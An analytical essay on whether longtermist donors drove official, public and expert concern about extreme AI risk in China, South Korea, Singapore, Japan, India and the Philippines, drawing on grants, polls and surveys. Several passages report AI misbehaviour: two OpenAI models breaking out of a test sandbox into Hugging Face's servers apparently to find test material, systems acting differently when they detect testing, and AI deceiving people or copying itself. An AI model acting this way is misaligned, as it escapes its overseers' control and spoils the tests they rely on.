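The Safe AI Forum runs the series. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk worked on the first meeting with FAR.AI and later founded the Forum. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) says the Forum began as a project fiscally sponsored by FAR.AI and is now independent. Databases may therefore list early donations under FAR.AI's name. The Forum's stated purpose, in *Our mission*, is to minimize extreme AI risks through global coordination, rather than to address bias or privacy.

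| Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $1,167,513 | The Forum's work on AI policy |
| Packard Foundation, 2025 | $300,000 | The Dialogues |
| Packard Foundation, 2026 | $150,000 | Core support for the Dialogues |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | No figure |

Good Ventures lists the Open Philanthropy money under potential risks from advanced AI. The Packard Foundation isn't a longtermist funder. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists the 2026 grant under "Just Societies", alongside democracy and rights. Packard gave 28% of the roughly $1.6 million in known funding, so even these meetings do not depend entirely on funders who fear extinction.

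It is hard to show that the Dialogues made anyone in China more worried. Zhang had signed the extinction statement five months before the first one, and organizers naturally invite people who already take the subject seriously. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in Science in May 2024, warned of an irreversible loss of human control. Its co-authors included Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the government on AI. But a first version had appeared in October 2023, the same month as the Oxford meeting, so they must already have been working together.

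The meetings may have mattered more for the protection they gave Chinese signatories. A Chinese scientist who alone warns of extinction can seem eccentric, or seem to be repeating American talking points. Signing beside Yao in Beijing, at an event that a respected Chinese institute helped host, is much safer. Nobody has measured this effect, but it would explain why so many senior people signed the statements.

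Chinese and American experts also had other places to talk. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy reports holding 14 rounds of an unofficial dialogue on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019 (Tsinghua CISS, 2026). The dialogue began four years before the Oxford meeting, but it deals with military and security questions, so experts were less likely to pick up the argument about extinction there.

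### Foreign ideas and Chinese reasons for using them

*Human Existential Risk and Frontier AI Research* (Yu, 2026), a column on the Chinese news site Sina Finance, takes its definition of existential risk from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and its account of longtermism from the Global Priorities Institute. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of both Oxford institutes. The column presents the Future of Humanity Institute's findings as new, although the institute closed in 2024. It also summarizes *Situational Awareness*, an essay on the coming of superintelligence by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at the FTX Future Fund before he joined OpenAI.

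These grants may have done more to spread longtermist arguments in China than any grant with China in its title, although none of them was for China. They funded research in Oxford, which a columnist summarized for a large Chinese audience years after it was published. A database would record the money as British by recipient, place of work and subject.

*Qiushi* has used the same material. *Who Should Take the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong, 2026), published on the journal's website in July, explains misaligned goals through Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips. It then cites Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who puts the chance of AI slipping completely out of control at 10% to 20%. The article also presents the French-born AI scientist Yann LeCun as a critic of such fears, but Zhong sides with those who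 consider the risk real.

Hinton gave this figure in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, a large event that Chinese authorities organize. He also attended the fourth International Dialogue while in Shanghai. Foreign donors may have helped to bring him, but the Chinese organizers also wanted him there, and he was already famous enough to get the message across without help from either.

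Zhong was responding to an incident that OpenAI had disclosed earlier that month. Two of the company's models broke out of a restricted environment during a test of their hacking skills and got into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to look for material about the test. Zhong compares them to a student who leaves the exam hall to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. After an incident like that, people could find loss of control plausible without any philanthropic funding.

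American AI companies spread some of the concern about extreme AI risk themselves. Cowhig (2026), in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translates a Chinese report from 10 September about three Anthropic researchers who had warned that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The *Global Times* took the story from the American outlet Axios, and Guangming Online, another state outlet, passed it on. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the warnings drew attention in China, where policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks.

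Chinese writers also had domestic reasons to repeat these warnings. Most of the leading models are American, so an article about dangerous frontier models is largely about American companies. Zhong blames the incident on Washington's preference for markets over safety. The Chinese Communist Party wants to keep control of society, so it can readily accept that AI should stay under control, without any influence from Bostrom.

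But the framing is awkward for Beijing too. Tsinghua CISS, one of China's leading security think tanks, has described "existential risks" from "frontier models" as American vocabulary that makes Silicon Valley companies both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. The centre contrasts this with China's official position that AI safety is a global public good and that a few nations should not monopolize the governance of AI risks. *Qiushi* used the language of survival even though CISS had treated it as a rival's vocabulary.

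The British mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, before any of the funders existed, when he imagined a machine that could design better machines. Longtermist donors funded university work on such ideas for a decade when few others would, but *Superintelligence*, the book that brought them to Chinese readers, came out before Open Philanthropy had funded its author. The donors' money probably made the Chinese discussion better informed and may have started it some years earlier, but the discussion would likely have happened without it.

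### South Korea's safety institute and AI law

South Korea has a state AI safety institute and a law with special duties for very large models, yet almost no longtermist money is known to have gone there. Its effective altruist group is small and appears to have no public membership figure. Open Philanthropy paid an individual to translate material into Korean, and the $1 million it spent on influencing South Korean foreign aid went to an American consultancy. The Singapore AI Safety Hub has published research with the South Korean government, so some foreign donations have at least supported work with Korean officials.

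Ordinary publishers brought out books on effective altruism and AI risk in Korean without waiting for translation grants. Peter Singer's and William MacAskill's introductions to effective altruism were available by 2017, the year *Superintelligence* appeared in Korean, and *Human Compatible* followed in 2021. The publishers evidently expected enough people to buy these books, but few of the buyers seem to have joined a group.

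The South Korean government's interest in advanced AI became visible in May 2024, when it hosted the AI Seoul Summit with Britain. Sixteen companies, including Samsung and the Korean internet company Naver, promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. A ministerial statement from the summit listed ways AI might escape human oversight, such as by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The statement is the closest South Korea has come to endorsing the idea that AI poses an extinction risk, but it goes no further than "severe risks", and more than two dozen other countries accepted the same wording.

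South Korea opened its AISI on 27 November 2024, inside a government electronics research institute near Seoul, with plans for about 30 staff. Its official purpose covers the technical limits of AI, human misuse and the possible loss of control over AI. Neither Japan's nor India's government has included loss of control as plainly. Twenty-four Korean companies, universities and research bodies joined a consortium to work with the institute.

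Much of the institute's work serves industry. The regular tests that Ajay, the engineer in Tokyo, admires are timed to a state programme to build Korean foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that companies build products on. Five teams started in August 2025, and the government reviews them about every six months and drops the weakest. Officials want South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Safety tests help them sell Korean models abroad and decide which team should get more computing power, so the institute would have plenty of work even without any concern in Seoul about human extinction.

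South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it promotes the industry or addresses responsible-AI concerns. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and they have extra duties when they use AI in areas such as medicine, hiring and loans. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

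The law's rules for the most powerful models cover any system that was trained using at least 10^26 calculations and meets further conditions in the government's decree. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents, and report to the science ministry.

That threshold is ten times the one in the European Union's AI Act. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 3 × 10^25 calculations, which is less than a third of the Korean threshold. A model of that size would need more than 33 trillion tokens to reach it. This part of the law therefore mainly affects foreign companies and places almost no burden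 on Korean ones.

The law's stated concern is people's lives, physical safety and basic rights. Extinction would violate all of these, but the text does not mention it, and a developer could comply by looking for other risks, such as help with cyberattacks. Unless the ministry asked specifically about loss of control, it would learn little from the reports about the danger that longtermist funders care about most.

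The 10^26 figure may have a faint link to philanthropy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10^26 calculations as its threshold for reporting large models, and Korean officials probably consulted it. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND, an American think tank, had helped to draft the order in the same year that it received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. But RAND's staff may not have chosen the figure, and Korean officials could easily have adopted it simply because it spared Korean companies.

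## Did funding create concern or follow it?

South Korea has almost no longtermist funding, yet its government made the possible loss of control over AI part of its AISI's official purpose. Foreign donors support a safety hub in Singapore, but the country's ministers seldom mention loss of control. If grants to a country made its officials worry about AI-caused extinction, we would expect more concern from Singapore's government than from South Korea's. Of the six countries, only the Philippines fits that explanation reasonably well.

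| Country | Known longtermist money for AI safety work | Strongest official language on extreme risk | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Almost none direct; $1.2M to the American charity behind the International Dialogues | Party journal warns of a threat to human survival | Concern |
| South Korea | Almost none beyond a translation grant | AISI's purpose includes loss of control | Concern |
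| Singapore | $336,000 to the hub, plus an unknown sum from Astralis | Government-backed Consensus discusses loss of control | Unclear |
| Philippines | About $24,000 to WhiteBox, plus newer grants of unknown size | House resolution reportedly mentions catastrophic risk | Probably money |
| Japan | $72,827 for one conference | G7 code lists models that copy themselves | Concern, among a few scientists |
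| India | $7,000 for a course, plus fellowships of unknown cost | Almost none | Little official concern to explain |

The rows are ranked from the strongest official language to the weakest. China comes first because its ruling party's journal wrote of human survival, though it devoted only one sentence to the danger. South Korea ranks above Singapore because an institute's purpose counts as government policy, whereas the scientists who contributed to the Singapore Consensus did not speak for ministers. The Philippines' ranking rests on a resolution whose wording is hard to check. Japan endorsed a code whose most alarming items probably came from Washington, and Indian officials talk far more about access to AI than about control over it.

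In China and Japan, scholars were writing about extreme risk by 2018, about five years before the Dialogues or the Tokyo conference. In Singapore, the state's testing programmes predate the hub's grants, but the first Consensus came out in the same year as the SFF grant. Funding probably came first in the Philippines, where the Centre for Effective Altruism was paying organizers by late 2020. The order can differ between ideas and organizations. Takahashi wrote about superintelligence years before anyone paid for a conference in Tokyo, but the non-profit he chairs grew out of that conference.

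Whether countries with more funding had stronger official language depends on how one counts a single grant, the money behind the Dialogues. Without it, the order from most to least funding is Singapore, Japan, the Philippines, India, South Korea, China. A rank correlation measures how well this order matches the order by strength of language, from −1 for exact opposites to +1 for a perfect match. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 52, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 52)/(6 × 35), or −0.49. Countries with more money therefore had, if anything, milder official language. Counting the Dialogues money as Chinese moves China from last place to first in funding and changes the correlation to +0.37.

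Singapore and South Korea are close in the ranking by language, and swapping them would change the two figures to −0.26 and +0.60. With only six countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. None of these figures comes close, and their sign depends on whether a payment to an American charity counts as money for China.

South Korea's officials adopted this language with almost no grants to the country, so grants were evidently not necessary. They were not sufficient either. A fiscal sponsor with "existential risk" in its name backed the Philippine course, but the course's students mostly studied chatbots, elections and call-centre work.

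### Why a grant in Oxford may matter in Seoul

Comparing countries in this way assumes that a grant changes minds mainly where the money is spent. Scholars who argue that philanthropy shaped AI safety describe a less local influence. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines the field's "epistemic culture", a sociologists' term for how a community decides what counts as knowledge and whom to believe. It traces the origins of three ideas that brought several communities together: effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety. It then describes how these ideas spread through online community-building (careers advice and web forums), AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

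None of these channels requires an office in Asia. Brian Tan in Manila drew on careers advice from London, and a columnist on Sina Finance summarized research from Oxford. If Ahmed and colleagues are right, donors should have influence even in countries without grants, which fits China and South Korea quite well. But this also makes their argument hard to refute with national data, because one could find almost no country that the ideas had not reached.

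Shazeda Ahmed, who speaks Mandarin and has studied AI in China, thinks familiar stories about AI help determine which research governments fund and how policymakers imagine the future (UCLA DataX, *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*). Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue in which her paper appeared, make a related argument about computer science. They say the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" limit what researchers can say in mainstream publications (quoted in Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). Industrialists and foundations are different groups, but they overlap, since Moskovitz and Tallinn both made their fortunes in technology.

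*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, gives the fullest history of the funding. It starts with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name, and Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Both had modest funding while they developed concepts, such as alignment, that the field still uses. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy then became the main funder. It had granted the field $330 million by 2023 and paid for students, conferences, fellowships and new organizations. Campos and Schiff call the importance of this money "difficult to overstate".

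But their chronology also supports the view that funding followed concern. The main ideas came before the large grants, and Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its AI policy grants after ChatGPT had made the subject popular. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the basic worry to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that increasingly capable machines could come to dominate people.

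The money probably mattered most for timing and organization. When the public suddenly took an interest in AI in 2023, the field already had trained people, a vocabulary and groups that could collect signatures from famous people within weeks. Without the money, someone would still have raised the danger of extinction, but there might not have been a one-sentence statement that both Chinese professors and American chief executives could sign.

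Grants could have affected the general public, AI researchers and officials differently. Most of the money went to researchers and policy specialists, and Campos and Schiff find little sign that the movement had reached the general public.

### Public worry across Asia

Very few pollsters ask about extinction from AI. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of 1,785 survey questions, has 124 questions from 37 countries on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Its three groups of questions on extinction or catastrophic risk contain only 21 questions in total, and none of them covers more than 10 countries.

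The best comparison for Asia is the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*. The polling company Deltapoll interviewed more than 1,100 adults online in each of Japan, Singapore and South Korea from 9 to 13 October 2023, along with similar numbers in six Western countries. It asked them whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. For China, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024 whether AI could eventually threaten the human race.

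Other polls cover vaguer worries. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) gives the share of Generation Z who call the dangers of AI "very serious". Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety* reports a poll by the research firm Forrester on whether people see AI as a serious threat to society. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) draws on interviews with 28,333 adults outside the United States, by phone in Japan and South Korea and in person in India. New Space Economy reports what share of adults in some of those countries were mainly concerned about AI.

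| Country | Extinction or threat to humanity | Broader worry |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 56% agreed it should be a global priority | 16% mainly concerned |
| Japan | Between 40% and 56% agreed it should be a global priority | 12% of Generation Z call the dangers very serious |
| Singapore | Between 40% and 56% agreed it should be a global priority | 28% see a serious threat to society |
| China | 17% of elite students agreed AI could threaten humanity | 13% of Generation Z call the dangers very serious |
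| India | No figure | 40% of Generation Z call the dangers very serious; 45% in big cities see a serious threat to society |
| Philippines | No figure | No figure |

South Korea's 56% was the highest figure among the nine countries, ahead of Britain and the United States, where donors have spent most of their money. Germany's was the lowest, at 40%. A sample of 1,142 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so chance does not explain the 16-point gap between South Korea and Germany.

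But many of those South Koreans were probably not very afraid. In the same poll, more of them thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks than thought the opposite. In early 2025, only 16% told Pew that they were mainly concerned, while 61% were equally concerned and excited. People can agree that the world should prevent extinction without thinking it likely. The poll's wording also came from the 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an organization that Open Philanthropy had funded. Longtermist money therefore helped supply the wording, though its effect on the answers is unclear.

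India is the country that least fits the idea that grants create public worry. Young Indians were as likely as young Americans to call AI's dangers very serious, and residents of India's big cities were much more likely than Singaporeans to see a serious threat. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) finds that nervousness about AI rose faster in India between 2024 and 2025 than in any other country surveyed. A $7,000 course in Hyderabad can't plausibly explain this. Indians may be thinking mostly of jobs and deepfakes, though, so the figures are weak evidence of concern about extinction.

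Few young people in Japan think AI is very dangerous, yet Japanese people are unusually pessimistic about it. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* reports that they have little confidence that AI will improve their lives, unlike respondents in China and, on some questions, South Korea. A poll that groups low expectations of AI with fear of it as negative attitudes will make Japan look more worried than it is.

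Corvino and Li's survey of Chinese students gives some support to the idea that funding created concern. Only 17% of the students agreed that AI could threaten humanity, and 64% disagreed. In a YouGov poll of Americans the year before, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause human extinction. The survey also found that 35% of the students supported a six-month pause on large AI systems, compared with 51% to 61% of American adults in earlier polls. Concern was higher in the country with far more longtermist funding. But the American polls covered a cross-section of adults, while the Chinese respondents were students at two elite universities. The students also had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid, which could have made some of them careful about their answers.

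The difference disappears when people rank dangers. The students placed AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also put AI at the bottom of a similar list. YouGov's *English speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that 9% to 16% of people in the Western countries polled put AI among the three most likely causes, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. After a decade of grants in America and Britain, most people there still did not consider AI one of the most likely causes of human extinction.

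However, when asked which AI risk concerned them most, the same Chinese students chose extinction second most often, after surveillance. A newspaper could have used this survey to report either that China's best students dismiss extinction risk or that they rank it near the top.

By 2026, fear of losing control of AI had become common. *AI becomes a top global concern*, by Zhang and Johnson, describes a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan, Singapore, India, Indonesia and Vietnam. Many respondents said AI "taking control" was a major source of anxiety, although those in Vietnam and India were among the most optimistic about AI's effect on society.

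### What AI researchers believe

An effect of funding is more likely to show up among researchers, since funders paid for courses, papers and conferences aimed at them. The largest survey of researchers to include a direct question about extinction is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), from AI Impacts, a research group concerned with long-term AI risk. In October 2023 the group wrote to researchers who had published at six leading venues and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. It asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

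Researchers who had graduated in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those who had graduated in North America or Europe. If local grants drove belief, the Asian median should be the lower one. The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Many researchers with Asian degrees also work in California or London, where they could easily have encountered the argument for concern.

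Regional differences in when researchers expect human-level AI also predate most of the funding. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a 2016 survey in which Asian respondents expected human-level AI within 30 years, while North Americans expected it in 74. People who expect it sooner have more reason to worry about it, and almost no longtermist money for AI safety had reached Asia by 2016.

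Critics think the AI Impacts survey exaggerates concern everywhere. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to its framing and connects it with effective altruism. The survey's acknowledgements thank Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy's Alexander Berger. AI Impacts took some care to avoid bias, for example by describing the subject only vaguely in its invitations. But it cites a study in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. With an effect that large, a gap between 5% and 10% could easily come from the way of asking.

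O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, tried to avoid the problem by letting people answer in their own words. In mid-2024 they asked 4,260 AI researchers what one thing worried them most. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. Only about 3% named existential risk, and another 4% mentioned alignment or control. This does not really contradict the AI Impacts result, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fake videos, which already exist.

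O'Donovan and colleagues do not break the worries down by country, and the numbers would be tiny. About 300 of their respondents worked in China. At the overall rate, about ten people in China and about four in India would have named existential risk. The survey was also available only in English.

Other studies have the same difficulty. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts on AI risk, of whom only 17 said they were in Asia. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) relies on interviews, in which people familiar with Chinese AI research reported widespread doubt about an intelligence explosion. A professor from China said companies there mainly wanted to make money from applications. But interviewees reported similar scepticism in Britain, which has received a lot of longtermist funding.

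The evidence most favourable to the funders links familiarity with AI safety to concern about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety ideas were the least worried about catastrophe. AI Impacts likewise found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities. If reading the arguments persuades people, then donors who pay for translations and courses will create concern. But people who are already uneasy are more likely to read about AI safety, and neither survey shows how much of the pattern this explains.

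An event at Harvard in March 2026 shows how large the second effect can be. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who came to hear a discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Before the discussion began, the median attendee put the chance of AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment at 50%, ten times the usual figure among AI researchers. Kestin and Soares attribute this partly to who chose to attend. A survey taken only after the event could have mistaken the audience's existing concern for an effect of the talk.

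### Summits, chatbots and rogue agents

Officials respond to other governments as well as to their own scientists, and the dates suggest that diplomacy shaped much of their language. Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and quickly set up the first AI safety institute (Center for Data Innovation, 2024). Japan, Singapore and South Korea had received very different amounts of longtermist money, yet all three copied the institute within about a year. China signed the Bletchley declaration though it had received no known direct grants.

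Diplomacy is only partly a rival explanation, because donors may have influenced it. Campos and Schiff describe three events that kept extreme risk in the news before Bletchley: the open letter calling for a pause, Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google and the Center for AI Safety's statement. Groups with longtermist funding organized the letter and the statement, but Hinton resigned of his own accord. If the letter and the statement helped to persuade Britain to hold a summit, then grants in Boston and San Francisco contributed to the creation of South Korea's institute. It is unclear how much they contributed, since the British government had its own reasons to want a leading role in AI.

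Changes in the technology explain the timing of shifts in public opinion better than grants do. Ipsos (2026), which polled people in 32 countries, found that attitudes to AI changed suddenly between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared. They have not changed much since, even though longtermist funding for AI safety grew several times over after 2023. This weakens the case that donors drove public attitudes, although Ipsos measures general excitement and nervousness and could have missed a rise in worry about extinction.

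Incidents have a more visible effect on what people write. The break-in at Hugging Face by two OpenAI models prompted Zhong's article for *Qiushi* within weeks and made the front page of a major Japanese newspaper. Advances in AI models also led scientists to strengthen the Singapore Consensus, after they learned that some systems behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

But people can interpret the same incident differently. An editor could treat the break-in as ordinary bad security, while someone who has read Bostrom will see an early case of machines pursuing the wrong goal. Zhong explained it with Bostrom's paperclip story. So people probably became worried when they did because of events, and donors may have influenced which explanation was available to them.

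### How a useless grant can look effective

Grantees talk about extinction more than other people do, but funding may not be the cause. Funders look for people who already talk about it, and for places where such people have already organized, as in Singapore.

An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose that 200 people in one city apply to a fund. Eighty are already worried about extinction, and 80% of them will publicly warn about it within a year. The other 120 are only curious, and 10% of them will do the same. Grants don't change anyone's views or whether they speak out. The fund's staff are fairly good at recognizing worried people, so they give 40 of their 50 grants to worried applicants and 10 to curious ones.

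| | Worried | Curious | Warn in public | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 40 | 10 | 32 + 1 = 33 | 66% |
| Rejected | 40 | 110 | 32 + 11 = 43 | 29% |

A year later the funded applicants are more than twice as likely to have spoken out. The fund could truthfully state a gap of 37 percentage points in its annual report, but all of it would come from the choice of recipients.

The gap disappears if one compares only the worried people in each group, because 80% of them speak out in both. This comparison is harder for real evaluators because they see only application forms, and sensible applicants to a fund focused on extinction risk will sound worried whether or not they are. Surveying applicants before the funding decision would help, provided someone outside the fund ran the survey and kept the answers from its staff.

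The same thing can happen with countries. A funder that prefers places with an active group and a receptive government will end up making grants in Singapore, and Singapore will then look like a success. Conversely, if donors deliberately chose countries where nobody was worried, their grants would look useless even if they worked. The Long-Term Future Fund's grant for the Tokyo conference was partly such a case, since it was meant to make up for a lack of outreach in Asia.

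### What near misses could show

Six countries are too few to separate the possible causes. They differ in grants, but also in income, political system, AI industry size, role in the summits and access to English. A statistical model with those six factors would fit the six countries perfectly even if none of the factors mattered, because it would have at least as many parameters as countries. Adding more Asian countries would help only a little, because most of them would have no known grants and people in all of them can read the same websites.

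Comparing individual applicants is more promising. Most funders have to set a cutoff, and the people just above it usually differ little from those just below. In the invented city, suppose the ten lowest-ranked applicants who got a grant included six worried people and four curious ones, and so did the ten highest-ranked who missed out. About five people in each group would later warn about extinction, and the comparison would correctly show that the grants had no effect. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

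Ten people on each side of the funding line would be far too few. A researcher would need about 170 on each side to have a good chance of detecting that grants raised the share who speak out from 50% to 65%, and Asia cannot supply that many. In Japan, nearly all the known applications in 2026 failed, so there are hardly any funded applicants to compare with the rejected ones.

Worldwide, there are enough applicants to compare those who were funded with those who were narrowly rejected. The Long-Term Future Fund has made hundreds of grants and turned down many more applications, and BlueDot has made over a thousand. Either could let an outside researcher contact both groups a few years later. The researcher should ask separately how likely they think extinction is and whether they still work on AI safety. A grant may well do far more to keep people in the field than to change their beliefs.

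Some people who just missed a grant will have found money elsewhere, which would make the first funder's grants look less useful than they were. Campos and Schiff describe a similar dispute over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics think it sped up AI progress, and defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere. A study of near misses also shows little about the strongest applicants, whom any funder would have chosen, or about the officials and journalists whom recipients later talk to.

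A funder could better tell whether its grants create concern about AI safety by awarding some of them at random. If its staff cannot decide between 40 applicants for 20 small grants, they could pick the 20 at random and follow up with all 40. The funder would give up almost nothing beyond the effort of following up, since its staff had already said they could not choose between the applicants. After several rounds, a fund that reserved some of these places for applicants in Manila, Delhi and Tokyo would have the first direct evidence of how its money affects people's beliefs in Asia.
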